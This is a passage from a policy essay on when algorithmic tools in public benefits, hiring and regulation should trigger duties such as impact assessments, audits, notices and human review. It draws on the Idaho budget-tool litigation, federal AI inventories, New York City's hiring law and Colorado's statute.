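The organisation sends the results to the national market surveillance authority, and public bodies must also put a summary in an EU database. The organisation can reuse an earlier assessment for a similar case, but it must update any part that goes out of date.

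Under such a duty, the Arkansas department would have had to consider what happens to a person who cannot leave her bed if the algorithm gives her too few hours of care. That might have prompted someone to let nurses override the algorithm. But Article 27 doesn't require the organisation to consult the people affected or measure how often the system is wrong, and the authority doesn't have to approve the assessment before use begins. An agency could therefore describe the risk accurately and start using the system without finding out how common the harm was.

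### The record an auditor would need

A court that insists on seeing how a tool was made can uncover faulty data. *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho, describes how the state built its Budget Tool for disabled people's care. The state started with 3,512 records and discarded about 1,300 as plainly wrong. Many of the rest had unknown identity numbers, missing payments or impossible values, such as a personal budget of $24 million. The software could use only 733 records, or 21% of the original total.

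The state argued that 733 was still a large enough sample. The judge replied that so many known errors suggested unknown ones, and a state analyst had found one region substantially under-represented. The judge was right to look beyond the sample's size, because even a large sample can mislead badly if the missing people differ from those who remain.

State employees estimated that the tool gave 10% to 15% of people too little. While the state still let staff reconsider the tool's figures, staff raised 62% of the budgets they reviewed. People who asked for reconsideration were probably more likely than others to have been given too little, so 62% is not the tool's overall error rate. It should still have led the state to investigate, but the state abolished the reconsideration process instead.

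The judge held that the tool was so unreliable that using it violated due process, and ordered the state to work with the plaintiffs' lawyers on a plan to improve the tool and test it regularly. A manager testified that the state had always meant to test the tool but had stopped on legal advice during the lawsuit. The advice makes sense for a defendant, because any errors a test finds become evidence for the other side. The parties settled in 2016, but Idaho still had no fair replacement in November 2025, according to *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a page by the ACLU of Idaho, which represents the plaintiffs.

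To reverse that incentive, Caputo proposes that agencies keep a "Model and System Dossier" for every AI system they rely on in making rules or deciding cases. The dossier would become part of the official record that courts review, and it would be more detailed for systems that deny disability benefits than for those that sort mail. The table compares its nine elements with what the litigation revealed about Idaho.

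| Element of the dossier | What Idaho would have had to write |
|---|---|
| The system's role, and how much discretion people have | The tool set the budget, and hearing officers could not change it |
| Sources and gaps in the data | 733 usable records out of 3,512, too few of them from one region |
| Measured performance, overall and by group | Staff estimates only |
| Stress tests, which look for ways the system fails | Nobody had checked whether the tool cut budgets arbitrarily |
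| Plan for monitoring | No yearly recalculation, though staff knew the tool needed it |
| Explanations available for each decision | A dollar amount for each need, but no reason for a cut |
| Log of changes | New weights, variables and starting figure in July 2011 |
| Who answers for the system | Managers looked at complaints, but nobody counted inadequate budgets |
| Limits imposed by vendors | A publisher's copyright kept the assessment booklet out of hearings |

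Filling in the right-hand column would have embarrassed some officials into reconsidering the launch, though it would not have fixed the tool. The completed column would also have saved the plaintiffs several years, since their lawyers had to get most of these facts from depositions. But an agency may fill any such record with reassuring generalities, and US agencies already leave gaps in the safeguard records they have to keep.

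### When an update needs its own process

The change recorded in that log for July 2011 led to the Idaho lawsuit. Many people's budgets fell, and their letters gave only the new amount. The state argued that calculating a lower budget was not an action that required notice, but the federal appeals court disagreed, according to Midpage's summary of the 2015 ruling. Each person was therefore entitled to reasons for the cut to their own budget. The notice rules did not require the state to explain to the public why it had changed the formula.

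Caputo would require that explanation for a material model change, meaning an update large enough to matter to the people under it. He looks for four signs:

- **Outcomes:** approval rates shift by more than a threshold set in advance.
- **Reasoning:** the model relies on different factors, such as medical evidence where it used to rely on work history. Total approvals may stay the same, but claimants need to know what to send.
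- **Populations:** results get worse for one group, even if accuracy improves overall.
- **Architecture:** the agency replaces the type of model instead of retraining the old one.

A change in architecture seems the weakest sign that a system's answers have changed, because a new type of model may give the same answers and a small edit to a prompt can change thousands of them. It is still a useful reason to run tests, since the agency knows about it before launch.

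Suppose an agency decides 40,000 claims a year with a model's help, and after an update the approval rate drops from 62% to 57%. The agency would then deny 2,000 more claims a year. It should notice the drop within a week or two, because about 770 claims arrive each week and chance alone would rarely move the weekly approval rate by more than three and a half points.

A recession that brought in weaker claims could also have caused the drop. The agency can check whether the update contributed by running both versions on the same old files. Suppose the new version recommends denying 3,500 claims that the old one would have approved, and approving 1,500 that the old one would have denied. Recommended approvals fall by 2,000, but the update changes the recommendation on 5,000 claims, which the approval rate alone would not reveal.

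Experts could then decide 200 of the 3,500 newly denied cases again. If they find that 120 of those people should have been approved, the update is probably producing about 2,100 wrong denials a year and the agency should withdraw it. If only 10 should have been approved, the update has mostly corrected old mistakes. The agency would still owe the public an explanation, because claimants would otherwise prepare their cases for a standard that no longer applies.

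After a material change, Caputo would have the agency update the dossier, notify the public and explain the expected effect, which he describes as lighter than a full round of public comment. Yet he also argues that an update that alters the standard in substance amends the rule and should go through the ordinary process for amending rules. Both can be true only if agencies can tell a material change from one that amends the rule. An agency could, for example, promise notice when an update alters 2% of results and public comment when it alters 10%. The update above alters 12.5%, so it would require public comment. The agency should measure from the last version that went through the process, or a series of small updates could produce the same 2,000 denials without any notice.

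American courts may not be able to impose this themselves. In *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers* (2015), the Supreme Court barred judges from demanding public comment on changes to an agency's interpretation of a rule when the statute doesn't require it. Caputo answers that his trigger applies only where the rule has changed in fact. An agency would reply that the written rule is the same and the model merely applies it. Some judges would probably accept that, so legislation would be a safer basis.

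The Colorado General Assembly's new statute already includes a trigger for updates, but for a narrower purpose. It defines a "material update" as one that a developer knows, or should know, is likely to materially affect a system's outputs, performance or stated intended use. Bug fixes count only if they have such an effect. The developer must tell the businesses that use the system about a material update within a reasonable time and keep its change logs for three years.

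That duty is useful because an agency can't test an update that a vendor installs without telling it. But the statute does not require the business to test the update or tell the public about it. A person refused after an update can ask for the version number, but that is of little use unless she knows what changed between versions. An organisation that builds a tool only for its own use does not count as a developer, so it doesn't have to notify anyone when it changes the tool. Nor does anyone have to give notice when a business buys a scoring tool and lowers the score at which it refuses people from 80 to 75. More people will be refused, but the change doesn't count as an update by the developer.

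### What a clean audit can show

Suppose auditors draw 150 of the agency's 40,000 decisions at random, redo each one from the original evidence and find no errors. If the true error rate were 2%, the chance of drawing 150 correct decisions in a row would be about one in twenty:

(1 − 0.02)^150 ≈ 0.05

The auditors can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 2%. Dividing three by the number of files audited is a quick way to get this figure. Since 2% of 40,000 is 800, an audit that finds no errors is still compatible with 800 wrong decisions a year.

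The audit provides almost no information about small groups. Suppose 3% of claimants, or 1,200 people, need an interpreter. A random sample of 150 files would contain about four or five of their files. Even if the tool were wrong about a third of the group, it would not be very surprising for all five decisions to be correct.

| Sample | Files | Errors found | Highest plausible error rate | Wrong decisions that could remain |
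|---|---|---|---|---|
| All claimants | 150 | 0 | 2% | 800 of 40,000 |
| Interpreter users within that sample | 5 | 0 | 45% | 540 of 1,200 |
| Separate sample of interpreter users | 150 | 0 | 2% | 24 of 1,200 |

If the tool wrongly decided 20% of this group's claims, 240 people a year would get the wrong result, and the main audit would still have about a 40% chance of drawing none of their files. Auditors can address this by sampling the group separately, as in the last row, but they have to choose the groups in advance and may not think of the one that the tool handles badly. They can use complaints and appeals to help identify it.

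These figures also help test Caputo's proposal, which he says fails if the cost of audits rises as fast as the complexity of the systems they cover. The number of claims adds little to the cost, because 150 files give nearly the same assurance about 40,000 claims as about 4 million. But an agency that checks 150 files from each of ten groups after each of four updates a year must read 6,000 files. At an hour per file, that would occupy between three and four full-time staff. The cost is reasonable for a programme with 40,000 claims and high stakes, but a small programme could spend more on auditing its tool than the tool saves.

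### Who checks the auditors, and what a claimant gains

Caputo proposes that courts presume the technical side of an agency's decisions to be reasonable if the agency kept its dossier, tested and monitored the system, and had someone independent verify the results. He calls this "deference to audit". A challenger could still win by identifying a specific flaw, such as a bias that the tests missed, but not by arguing that AI is untrustworthy in general. Under this rule, Idaho's lawyers would have had a good reason to advise more testing.

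The presumption is only as reliable as the auditors. Caputo proposes audit units inside agencies, outside checks by inspectors general and the Government Accountability Office, and central review of the most important systems, perhaps in the White House budget office. He concedes that internal auditors may share their colleagues' blind spots. In June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ended Congress's power to protect the heads of expert agencies from removal by the President, so a White House auditor and the agency it audits would both answer to the President, who may want the tool to succeed. The Accountability Office is better placed to report bad news because it works for Congress, though it would need more technical staff.

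The planted-error test for reviewers also works on auditors. If auditors find only half of the planted errors, they are probably missing about half of the real ones, and their clean sample of 150 supports an upper limit on the error rate of roughly 4% instead of 2%. Courts should see that figure before they defer. They could also let a challenger's expert repeat the audit under an order that protects trade secrets, which Caputo suggests for vendors' confidential material.

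This proposal would both help and hurt a claimant. She would be less likely to face a badly faulty tool, and if she sued, the dossier would give her lawyer the kind of evidence the Idaho plaintiffs spent years extracting. But she would face a presumption against her on technical questions, and finding a specific flaw takes an expert whom few people on disability benefits can afford. Abiri adds that an audit measures a system's performance, but people also want to know what gives the system the right to govern them, to hear reasons, and to get a second look. A court that defers to an audit of the model should therefore still examine whether the officer dealt properly with the claimant's own evidence.

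The largest omission concerns people the tool has already harmed. When a court finds a fault, Caputo would often send the matter back to the agency without cancelling past decisions, because cancelling millions of them could leave people's cases unresolved, including many the fault did not affect. That is sensible but incomplete. If auditors discover that a tool has misread interpreter users' claims for two years, correcting the model helps only future applicants. The agency should have to search its records for decisions the fault could have changed, reopen them and write to the people concerned, without waiting for them to appeal. It can do this only if it has recorded which version of the model it used on each claim.

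## How thresholds fail in practice

An agency that never classifies a tool as covered does not have to keep a dossier on it, test its reviewers or write to people who were misjudged. All the heightened duties depend on this classification, and the organisation that makes it is usually the one that would pay for them. A threshold can fail by missing decisions that need the duties (under-triggering), or by catching so many that the duties become expensive or meaningless (over-triggering). An organisation can also accept that the duties apply and then not perform them.

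These failures leave traces in records, though nearly every trace could also have an innocent explanation.

| Failure | What an outsider may find | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Relabelling | A tool becomes "decision support", but the software and the staff's work stay the same | The old label was wrong |
| Splitting a decision into steps | Several tools score the same person, and the agency assesses each tool alone | The tools serve different purposes |
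| Self-classification | Two offices label the same tool differently | They use it differently |
| Broad exemptions and waivers | Many uses in one exempt category, or waivers that never end | The category is common and harmless |
| Empty compliance | Blank fields, safeguards still "in process" after launch, audits with missing data | Someone did the work but did not publish it |
| Over-triggering | Near-identical letters, longer waits, abandoned tools and rules | Similar cases, fewer staff, poor tools |

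### Staying below the line

Relabelling a system is the easiest way to avoid the duties, and British figures show how hard it is to detect. In 2024, only 1% of British businesses that handle digitised personal data, and 10% of large ones, said they used automated decision-making. The ICO's draft impact assessment adds that many organisations classify their systems as "AI-enabled analytics" or "decision support". It infers that solely automated decisions are rare because people stay involved in many systems, and does not accuse the organisations of evasion.

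In a government survey, 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs. Whether the law applies to them depends on those checks, but the survey relies on the organisations' own accounts. A company with a reviewer in name only would give the same answer as one with a careful reviewer.

Colorado's older privacy law gives companies a reason to label their decision processes "human involved". The law lets people opt out of profiling that companies use for decisions about loans, housing, jobs and similar matters. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, a company must honour an opt-out request if its process is "solely automated" or "human reviewed", but may refuse if the process is "human involved" and the company supplies certain information.

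An employer may be able to avoid a threshold by splitting an automated assessment into several scores. New York City's rules on hiring software cover a score that an employer weighs more heavily than any other criterion. Suppose an employer combines three automated scores worth 23% each with an interview worth 31%. The rules arguably cover none of the scores, because each counts for less than the interview, even though together they make up 69% of the result.

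American environmental law has dealt with a similar trick. A highway agency could avoid a full review by dividing a long road into short stretches, none of which would do enough damage to require one. Courts call this segmentation and make agencies assess connected parts together. A comparable rule for AI would count together all the outputs about a person that an officer sees before deciding.

Exemptions are harder to criticise because most of them make sense. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting*, from the White House Office of Management and Budget, lets federal agencies report 20 common uses collectively, including sorting email, drafting documents and summarising long reports. An agency must still list a use separately if it decides the use is high-impact. But the person compiling the inventory may not be able to distinguish an officer who uses the office chatbot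 to summarise claimants' medical files from a colleague who uses it to summarise policy papers.

The guidance also requires agencies to answer questions about safeguards only for fully deployed uses. Nearly 60% of the federal uses with a known status are pilots or still in development, and a pilot can affect people. The inventories leave out AI that DOGE deployed, so they would not have revealed the ChatGPT prompt behind the cancellation of the humanities grants.

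An agency's chief AI officer may also waive a safeguard after finding in writing that it would increase overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The agency must tell OMB within 30 days and publish a summary. Waivers are probably a smaller problem than classification, because if an agency classifies the same use as not high-impact, none of the safeguards apply and it needs no waiver.

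### A change of wording in Washington

A change in the federal AI inventories offers a rough natural experiment. In 2024, agencies had to flag uses of AI that "control or significantly influence" outcomes, but for 2025 the test was whether the AI's output was a "principal basis" for a decision. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) matched more than 1,000 uses that appeared in both inventories under the same agency and name.

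Agencies kept the designation for 175 (85%) of the matched uses they had flagged in 2024 and removed it from 32. Nine of the 32 were law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice, and the 32 included tools that sort threats for FBI field offices. In more than half the 32 cases, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Eight other uses gained the designation, including some in medical billing and diagnosis. The number of flagged uses in the matched group therefore fell about 12%, from 207 to 183.

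Matching the uses rules out the explanation that agencies had a different mix of tools in 2025, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the wording. A new administration had taken over, OMB had revised its reporting instructions, and staff may have started using some tools differently. Officials also knew the phrase "principal basis" from the 2024 memorandum, so some may have just read it more strictly. The safest conclusion is that the narrower test gave agencies a ground for removing the label, and that they used it at least 17 times.

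The matching also found no 2025 counterpart for 144 of the 351 uses that agencies flagged in 2024, perhaps because agencies had renamed or dropped them. The share of flagged uses that lost their designation could therefore be anywhere from 9%, if all 144 kept it under new names, to 50%, if none did.

The overall share of flagged uses is even less informative. It fell from 16.5% in 2024 to 12.3% in 2025, although the number rose from 351 to 445. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that NASA listed 425 uses, up from 18, mainly because it had started to include research. Only one of them is high-impact. Without NASA, the 2025 share would have been about 13.9%, so NASA's reporting accounts for roughly a third of the apparent decline.

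Offices that applied the same test in the same year classified similar uses differently, which is better evidence against self-classification. Immigration and Customs Enforcement exempted any use whose output was not the principal basis for a decision. Customs and Border Protection, in the same department, labelled such uses high-impact while noting that the output was not the "sole basis" for action. Two Department of Justice offices listed what appears to be the same tool, PATTERN, which predicts whether prisoners will reoffend, but only one called it high-impact. PATTERN has helped determine who can leave prison early, and Brookings found no further details of its safeguards in the inventory.

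Across the whole 2025 inventory, agencies presumed 110 uses were high-impact and then decided they were not. That is about one for every four uses they labelled high-impact. The 110 may include some of the 32 downgraded uses. Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings report, told FedScoop that the definition was "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's policy, said it would be much easier to establish whether AI is part of a decision than whether it is a principal basis for it.

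Some agencies removed high-impact labels from AI tools around April 2026, when they had to put the required safeguards in place or stop using the tools. The timing suggests they may have wanted to avoid the safeguards, but many officials also first examine a label carefully when a deadline arrives.

More than 85% of the deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about safeguards, counting those for which agencies described a safeguard as "in process" although the system was already running. An agency may report a safeguard that doesn't work, or have one that it didn't report. Friedler noted that the Department of Veterans Affairs published less detail than the year before but may have been taking the same care.

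Because agencies report on themselves, the inventories cannot show how many unlabeled uses should have been labeled high-impact. They can also make an honest agency look bad. An agency that labels 50 uses high-impact and completes the safeguards for 30 has 20 visible failures, but it would have had none if it had labeled only those 30.

### The hiring law that few employers said applied to them

New York City's Local Law 144 has regulated hiring and promotion software since July 2023. Each year, an employer must have an independent auditor check a covered tool for differences in results by sex and race. The employer must also publish a summary and tell candidates about the tool. The law covers software that employers use to "substantially assist or replace" their discretion. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that the city's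 rules limit this phrase to three situations: the employer relies only on the output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a different conclusion. Two employers can therefore rank applicants with the same software but have different duties, depending on how they use its output.

In late 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers for the required audits and notices, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found 18 audits and 13 notices (Wright and colleagues, 2024, *Null Compliance*). Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit. Most of the 391 employers were ones that hire Cornell graduates. The students did not apply for jobs, so they would have missed notices sent only to applicants.

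The researchers use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider cannot tell why an employer's audit is missing. The employer may not use such software, may be breaking the law, or may have decided that its software has too little influence on decisions for the law to apply. When the researchers contacted the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of them said the law did not apply to them. Another said it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York.

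*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer search that found more audits but few additional employers. The 116 audits collected by November 2024 covered about 2% of the 500 largest American companies. More than 98% of those 500 companies use software to track applications, but some of that software only stores applications, so the gap does not measure how many companies broke the law.

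Some employers have probably misread when New York City's law on AI in hiring applies. The co-founder of a firm that audits hiring tools said many employers claim the law does not cover them because their tool "doesn't entirely replace human decision-making", according to NYSSCPA's *New York City’s Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024). That argument fails because the city's rules also cover a tool that counts for more than any other factor in the decision. But an employer can rely on it for years if nobody asks why the employer considers itself exempt.

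The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement in December 2025. In two years, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had received two complaints about such tools, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026). When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's complaint line, 75% of their calls never reached the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer. Applicants also rarely know why they were rejected, so the small number of complaints is poor evidence that employers obeyed the law.

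The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. The choice of companies was a bigger weakness. Timko and Schmidt point out in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that all 32 came from researchers' lists of companies that had already published audits. The department had therefore inspected no employers that had exempted themselves from the law.

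The department's commissioner told the City Council in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025) that the department had no expertise in AI and had received no new resources for the job, which gives it some excuse. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but refused to study why so few people complained or to set up a way of finding violations without complaints. It also said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance, although its methods were very unlikely to find any.

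Enforcement may now improve. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has more money, more staff and a more aggressive commissioner, Sam Levine, whose early priorities include algorithmic decisions. A more active department could inspect the employers that exempted themselves, but under the present trigger an employer could still avoid coverage by giving its interviews slightly more weight than its software.

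### Audits that satisfy the rule and miss the bias

An employer that accepts Local Law 144 can also satisfy it with an uninformative audit. Auditors calculate an impact ratio by dividing a group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group. If an employer advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.8. American regulators traditionally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The law sets no minimum, but a low ratio could help a rejected applicant sue.

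Wright and colleagues found that only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. This may be because the tools were fair or because employers withheld unfavorable audits. Auditors told researchers in a related study that some clients had paid for audits and then kept them private. One employer had posted an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups and later took it down.

Not publishing an audit can be rational for an employer. The highest fine is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 for a year of one continuing violation. If an audit cost $30,000, an employer that cared only about money would comply once it thought its chance of being caught was above about 5%. If publishing the results also exposed it to $150,000 in expected legal costs, the chance would have to exceed 33%. The actual chance is far lower in a city that checks only employers with published audits.

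Missing data can also distort the result. If another 20 women in the example did not state their sex and the employer rejected them all, the true ratio would be 0.67, but the audited ratio would still be 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues found that, after allowing for such gaps, many of the tools they studied could fall below the usual standard.

Pooling data can also hide disparities. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) criticises the city's guidance for appearing to merge data from different jobs and even different employers. A tool might advance 40 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women for driving jobs, and 20 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women for office jobs. The ratio of the lower selection rate to the higher is 0.5 for each job, but the pooled ratio is 1.0 because 60 of 200 men and 60 of 200 women advance overall.

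### When there is too much process

Companies and officials often make the opposite complaint, that process takes time away from the work. Suppose an agency's 100 caseworkers decide 100,000 claims a year at 1.7 hours each. If a new duty adds half an hour to every claim and the agency hires nobody, they can decide only about 77,000. In the first year, about 23,000 people would be left waiting so that others could get fuller letters. Caseworkers under that pressure will also start reusing paragraphs, so the letters may not stay fuller for long.

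Environmental review is the standard American example of how such requirements can go wrong. Since 1970, federal agencies have had to write a detailed statement before major actions that significantly affect the environment. The White House's environmental council reported in 2020 that these statements had recently taken four and a half years on average. The statement for an 88-mile railway in Utah ran to more than 3,600 pages, and an appeals court still found it inadequate because it included too little about oil drilling and refining elsewhere. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in 2025 and told judges to defer more to agencies.

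Environmental impact statements grew long partly because opponents could sue over whatever they left out. AI dossiers could grow in the same way if courts overturned decisions because of a missing test. Yet full statements make up less than 1% of environmental reviews by the government's estimate, and about 95% of actions qualify for a quick exclusion. Some delays also come from funding or other permits. This experience is therefore a stronger argument against allowing lawsuits over every omission than against a broad threshold.

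Slow rulemaking can also delay protections against AI. New York City held two rounds of public comment on its hiring law and postponed it twice before it took effect. In Illinois, employers have had to tell workers about AI in employment decisions since January 2026, but the state has postponed the rules on what the notice must contain, according to Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). Federal agencies need advance approval for some surveys, which takes six to nine months, so getting permission to ask claimants whether they understood an agency's AI notices might take longer than the survey itself.

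People can also get more notices than they can use. The Cornell students struggled to find the hiring audits among the privacy policies, diversity reports and other disclosures on employers' websites. Fewer than a third of the documents they identified as possible audits were actually audits. Adding another page to these websites would satisfy a duty to disclose without helping many applicants.

The cost of compliance may lead organisations to abandon useful tools. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found that some employers had avoided hiring software because of Local Law 144, even though the city had not yet enforced it. Whether this helps or harms applicants depends on how the software compared with the people who replaced it. The law does not provide the evidence to judge this, because it requires no audit of human interviewers.

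### Colorado's retreat

Colorado's legislature faced the complaint about overload before its law had taken effect. In 2024 the state passed the first broad American statute on AI in important decisions. It would have given developers and users of high-risk systems a duty of care to avoid algorithmic discrimination, and required organisations using the systems to run risk management programmes and assess their systems' effects. Governor Jared Polis signed it but warned of a "complex compliance regime" and set up a group to revise it.

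Attempts to amend the law failed in the regular 2025 session and again in a special session that year. In April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued, arguing that parts of the law violated free speech and equal protection, and the federal Department of Justice moved to join the case. The state's attorney general agreed to delay enforcement. In May, large majorities in both houses repealed the law and passed the narrower one that takes effect in January 2027.

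Supporters of the change reasonably argued that the old law would have required a business to build a compliance programme for every high-risk system, including those that worked well. The new law relies mainly on notices, corrections and human review on request. A small lender can probably send a notice more easily than it can run a risk programme.

The privacy advocacy group EPIC objects in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) that the legislature removed important safety and testing requirements and exempted many of the industries most likely to use such systems. People also cannot sue under the new law. Until 2030, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation if a fix is possible, unless the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly, so a careless company can wait until it is caught to fix the problem.

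Colorado's old law never took effect, so its real cost is unknown and the state's own experience can't settle this dispute. The critics seem right about which duties the state should have kept. A notice reaches one person at a time, and by the time she asks for a review, the tool may have made the same mistake about thousands of others. The old law's impact assessments were its most likely way to catch such a mistake early. The legislature could have required them only for systems that affect many people, which would have spared most small businesses.

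Connecticut has moved in a similar direction with a law on employment tools that takes effect in October 2027 and requires notices but no bias audits. Legislators dropped an earlier proposal to make employers explain the main reasons for an adverse decision. Notices are cheap and employers can standardise them, which is presumably why they stay in bills when negotiators remove more useful duties.

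### Repairing the threshold

The simplest fix is to presume that certain uses meet the threshold and require the organisation to publish its reason for exempting any of them. The federal government already does part of this, which is how outsiders know about the 110 exempted uses. But agencies can too easily claim that an AI output is "not the principal basis" for a decision. An agency that gives this reason should have to show how often the output changes officers' decisions, using a trial that hides the output from some of them. The exemption should expire when the agency changes the tool or how its staff use it.

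This would have forced the two offices using PATTERN to explain their different answers. It would not help with uses that an agency never lists. A small agency may find even a modest trial expensive, but it could skip the trial and accept the duties.

Having outsiders classify the uses would remove the conflict of interest. A central office would need eight or nine full-time staff to spend four hours on each of the 3,611 federal uses. The larger risk is delay, since an agency might wait months for permission to use a harmless tool. Having outsiders examine only the exemptions would be more sensible. At two days each, one person could review the 110 exempted uses in about a year, and agencies could keep using the tools in the meantime if they applied the safeguards.

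Outside classifiers in the White House would face the same political pressure as auditors there. New York's experience also shows that expertise helps only if agencies use it. The department could have asked the city's technology office for help deciding which tools the law covered, but the Comptroller found that it rarely did.

Of these repairs, only random checks can reveal what a threshold misses. The federal inventory contains 3,166 uses without the high-impact label. If inspectors examined 150 of them at random and found that six should have had the label, the estimated total would be about 127. With a sample that small, the true number could plausibly be from about 50 to 270. At a day per use, the checks would take one person most of a year. Inspectors should also sample some systems that agencies left out of the inventory, which they could look for in purchasing records.

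To work in New York, random checks would have to include employers that have published nothing. Inspectors would ask to see the software, the weights and some recent hiring decisions. The department has promised to use interviews and demonstrations in its investigations, but it has not promised to look for employers nobody has complained about. Its new leadership could decide to do so without waiting for the City Council to rewrite the law's trigger.

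Inspectors should sample decisions above the threshold as well. If they find that reviewers of some low-stakes decision almost never change a result, even when inspectors plant errors, the agency should fix the review or end it. It could spend the time it saves on decisions that the threshold has missed. Colorado's legislators had no such evidence when they chose which duties to drop.

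## A set of criteria applied to five cases

The test below combines existing laws, rulings and proposals in a new way. No legislature or court has adopted it, and nobody has tried it on real decisions. An agency could use it as internal policy, but a legislature would also have to add penalties and a way to appeal.

1. **Decision (disputed).** An agency makes a decision when it gives, refuses, cuts, stops or demands something, or makes a rule, even if no official reached a conclusion. Selecting someone for an inquiry also counts. A message that only repeats an earlier decision does not.
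2. **Influence (disputed).** An AI output influences a decision if an official sees it before she decides, or if it takes effect without her. The agency can rebut this with a trial that hides the output from some officials. A tool that only summarises or drafts is exempt if the official reads the underlying evidence before deciding against anyone.
3. **Stakes.** The level depends on what a wrong decision could plausibly do to one person. Level 1 covers small losses that the agency can repay, and Level 2 covers larger ones. Level 3 covers the loss of a home, liberty, main income or essential care, and any other serious harm that money cannot put right. Good data and careful staff do not lower the level.
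4. **Duties (disputed).**
   - Level 1: a notice that names the tool and a person to contact.
   - Level 2: the notice, written reasons from an official who answers for them, and human review on request.
   - Level 3: all of Level 2, plus a second official who reviews the case before the decision takes effect and writes down her own grounds.
   - Any level: an audit, if the tool's errors could plausibly cost people more in total than the audit would.
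5. **Classification (disputed).** A named official classifies each use before it begins. Uses on a published list start at Level 3 unless the agency publishes its reasons for a lower level. Outsiders check all of those reasons and a random sample of the other uses.
6. **Exit.** A use moves to a lower level, or leaves the test, only if the agency publishes evidence that clause 2 or 3 allows it. The exemption lasts two years.
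7. **Reopening.** The agency classifies a use again if a change to the tool, the cut-off score or the way staff work alters more than 2% of results, or if appeals reveal a repeated error. When it finds a fault, it also looks for past decisions that the fault affected and corrects them.

### Where drafters will disagree

Clause 1 covers selection for an inquiry because some people lose money or give up before anyone refuses them. The objection is that agencies constantly choose whom to inspect, and most of these choices take up only an hour or two of the person's time. A drafter who wanted to cover only final acts could still treat a claim as refused once it had been on hold for 60 days.

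Clause 2 makes the agency prove that its tool had no effect, because only the agency can run the trial. But a small agency may be unable to prove this. If it decides 100 claims a year and hides the tool's output for half of them, a measured gap of 20 percentage points in denials could be wrong by about 17 points in either direction. The agency might have to perform the duties for a tool that changes nothing. With so few claims, the duties would be a small burden, so presuming an effect still seems the better default.

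The most expensive duty in clause 4 is review before a Level 3 decision takes effect. A first-time applicant gets no money while the second official reads her file, so the review lengthens her wait. A legislature could therefore require this review only before an agency cuts or stops support that someone already receives. But a person wrongly refused her main income may lose her home just as quickly as one whose payments stop. The idea that the reviewer should write her own grounds comes from Caputo, who proposes it for the highest-stakes decisions as a kind of "proof of work". It would make it harder to sign without reading the file, although a reviewer could ask a chatbot to write the grounds.

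Clause 5 leaves the first classification to the agency. This avoids the delay of going through a central office, but the agency must also meet the requirements of a high level, so it has a reason to choose a low one. Naming the responsible official is less controversial, but does little by itself. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on the control of the most advanced AI systems, asks who inside an organisation can stop a system rather than only recommend stopping it. If the named official can classify a tool but not stop it, naming them will mostly just identify someone to blame.

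### The five results

| Case | Is there a decision? | Did AI influence it? | Level | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disability denial written after an AI summary | Yes | Yes, unless the officer read the file | 3 | A second official reads the file before the denial takes effect |
| Fraud score that selects a household for inquiry | Yes, under the disputed part of clause 1 | Yes | 1 if payments continue, 3 if they stop | Prompt notice, and an audit of whom the score selects |
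| Automated fee reminder | No, it repeats an existing bill | Does not arise | None | No duties |
| Safety regulation amended from an AI draft | Yes | Yes, unless officials read the evidence first | 3 | Officials explain the choices in the draft and check its sources |
| AI developer that lets a model set when safety evaluations run | Yes, it works like a rule | Yes | 3 | A person must approve the change, but no court enforces this |

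The disability denial is at Level 3 because it withholds a main source of income. If the file has 80 pages of about 300 words each, reading it takes roughly 96 minutes. An agency that refuses 20,000 such claims a year would need 32,000 hours, or about 18 full-time staff, to read every refused file a second time. The agency could instead have the first officer read the whole file whenever she is inclined to refuse, which would exempt the summary under clause 2. Most agencies would probably choose this, because it takes about the same reading time and needs no second official. Either way, somebody would read the specialist's letter on page 61. The exemption is imperfect, since an officer who has read the summary may skim the file for facts that confirm it.

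For the household with the fraud score, the level depends on whether the agency keeps paying during the inquiry. Suppose the agency selects 1,500 households that each receive $600 a month, the inquiries last two months, and 300 of the households turn out to be ineligible. If the agency keeps paying, it gives $360,000 to ineligible households and may recover some of it later. If it stops, 1,200 eligible households wait for a total of $1.44 million, and some may miss their rent. The test lets the agency stop payments only after a second official has reviewed the household's file, which gives the agency a reason to reserve this step for strong cases. The notice can leave out why the model selected the household. A legislature might also let the agency delay the notice until an investigator first makes contact, to reduce the risk that someone destroys evidence.

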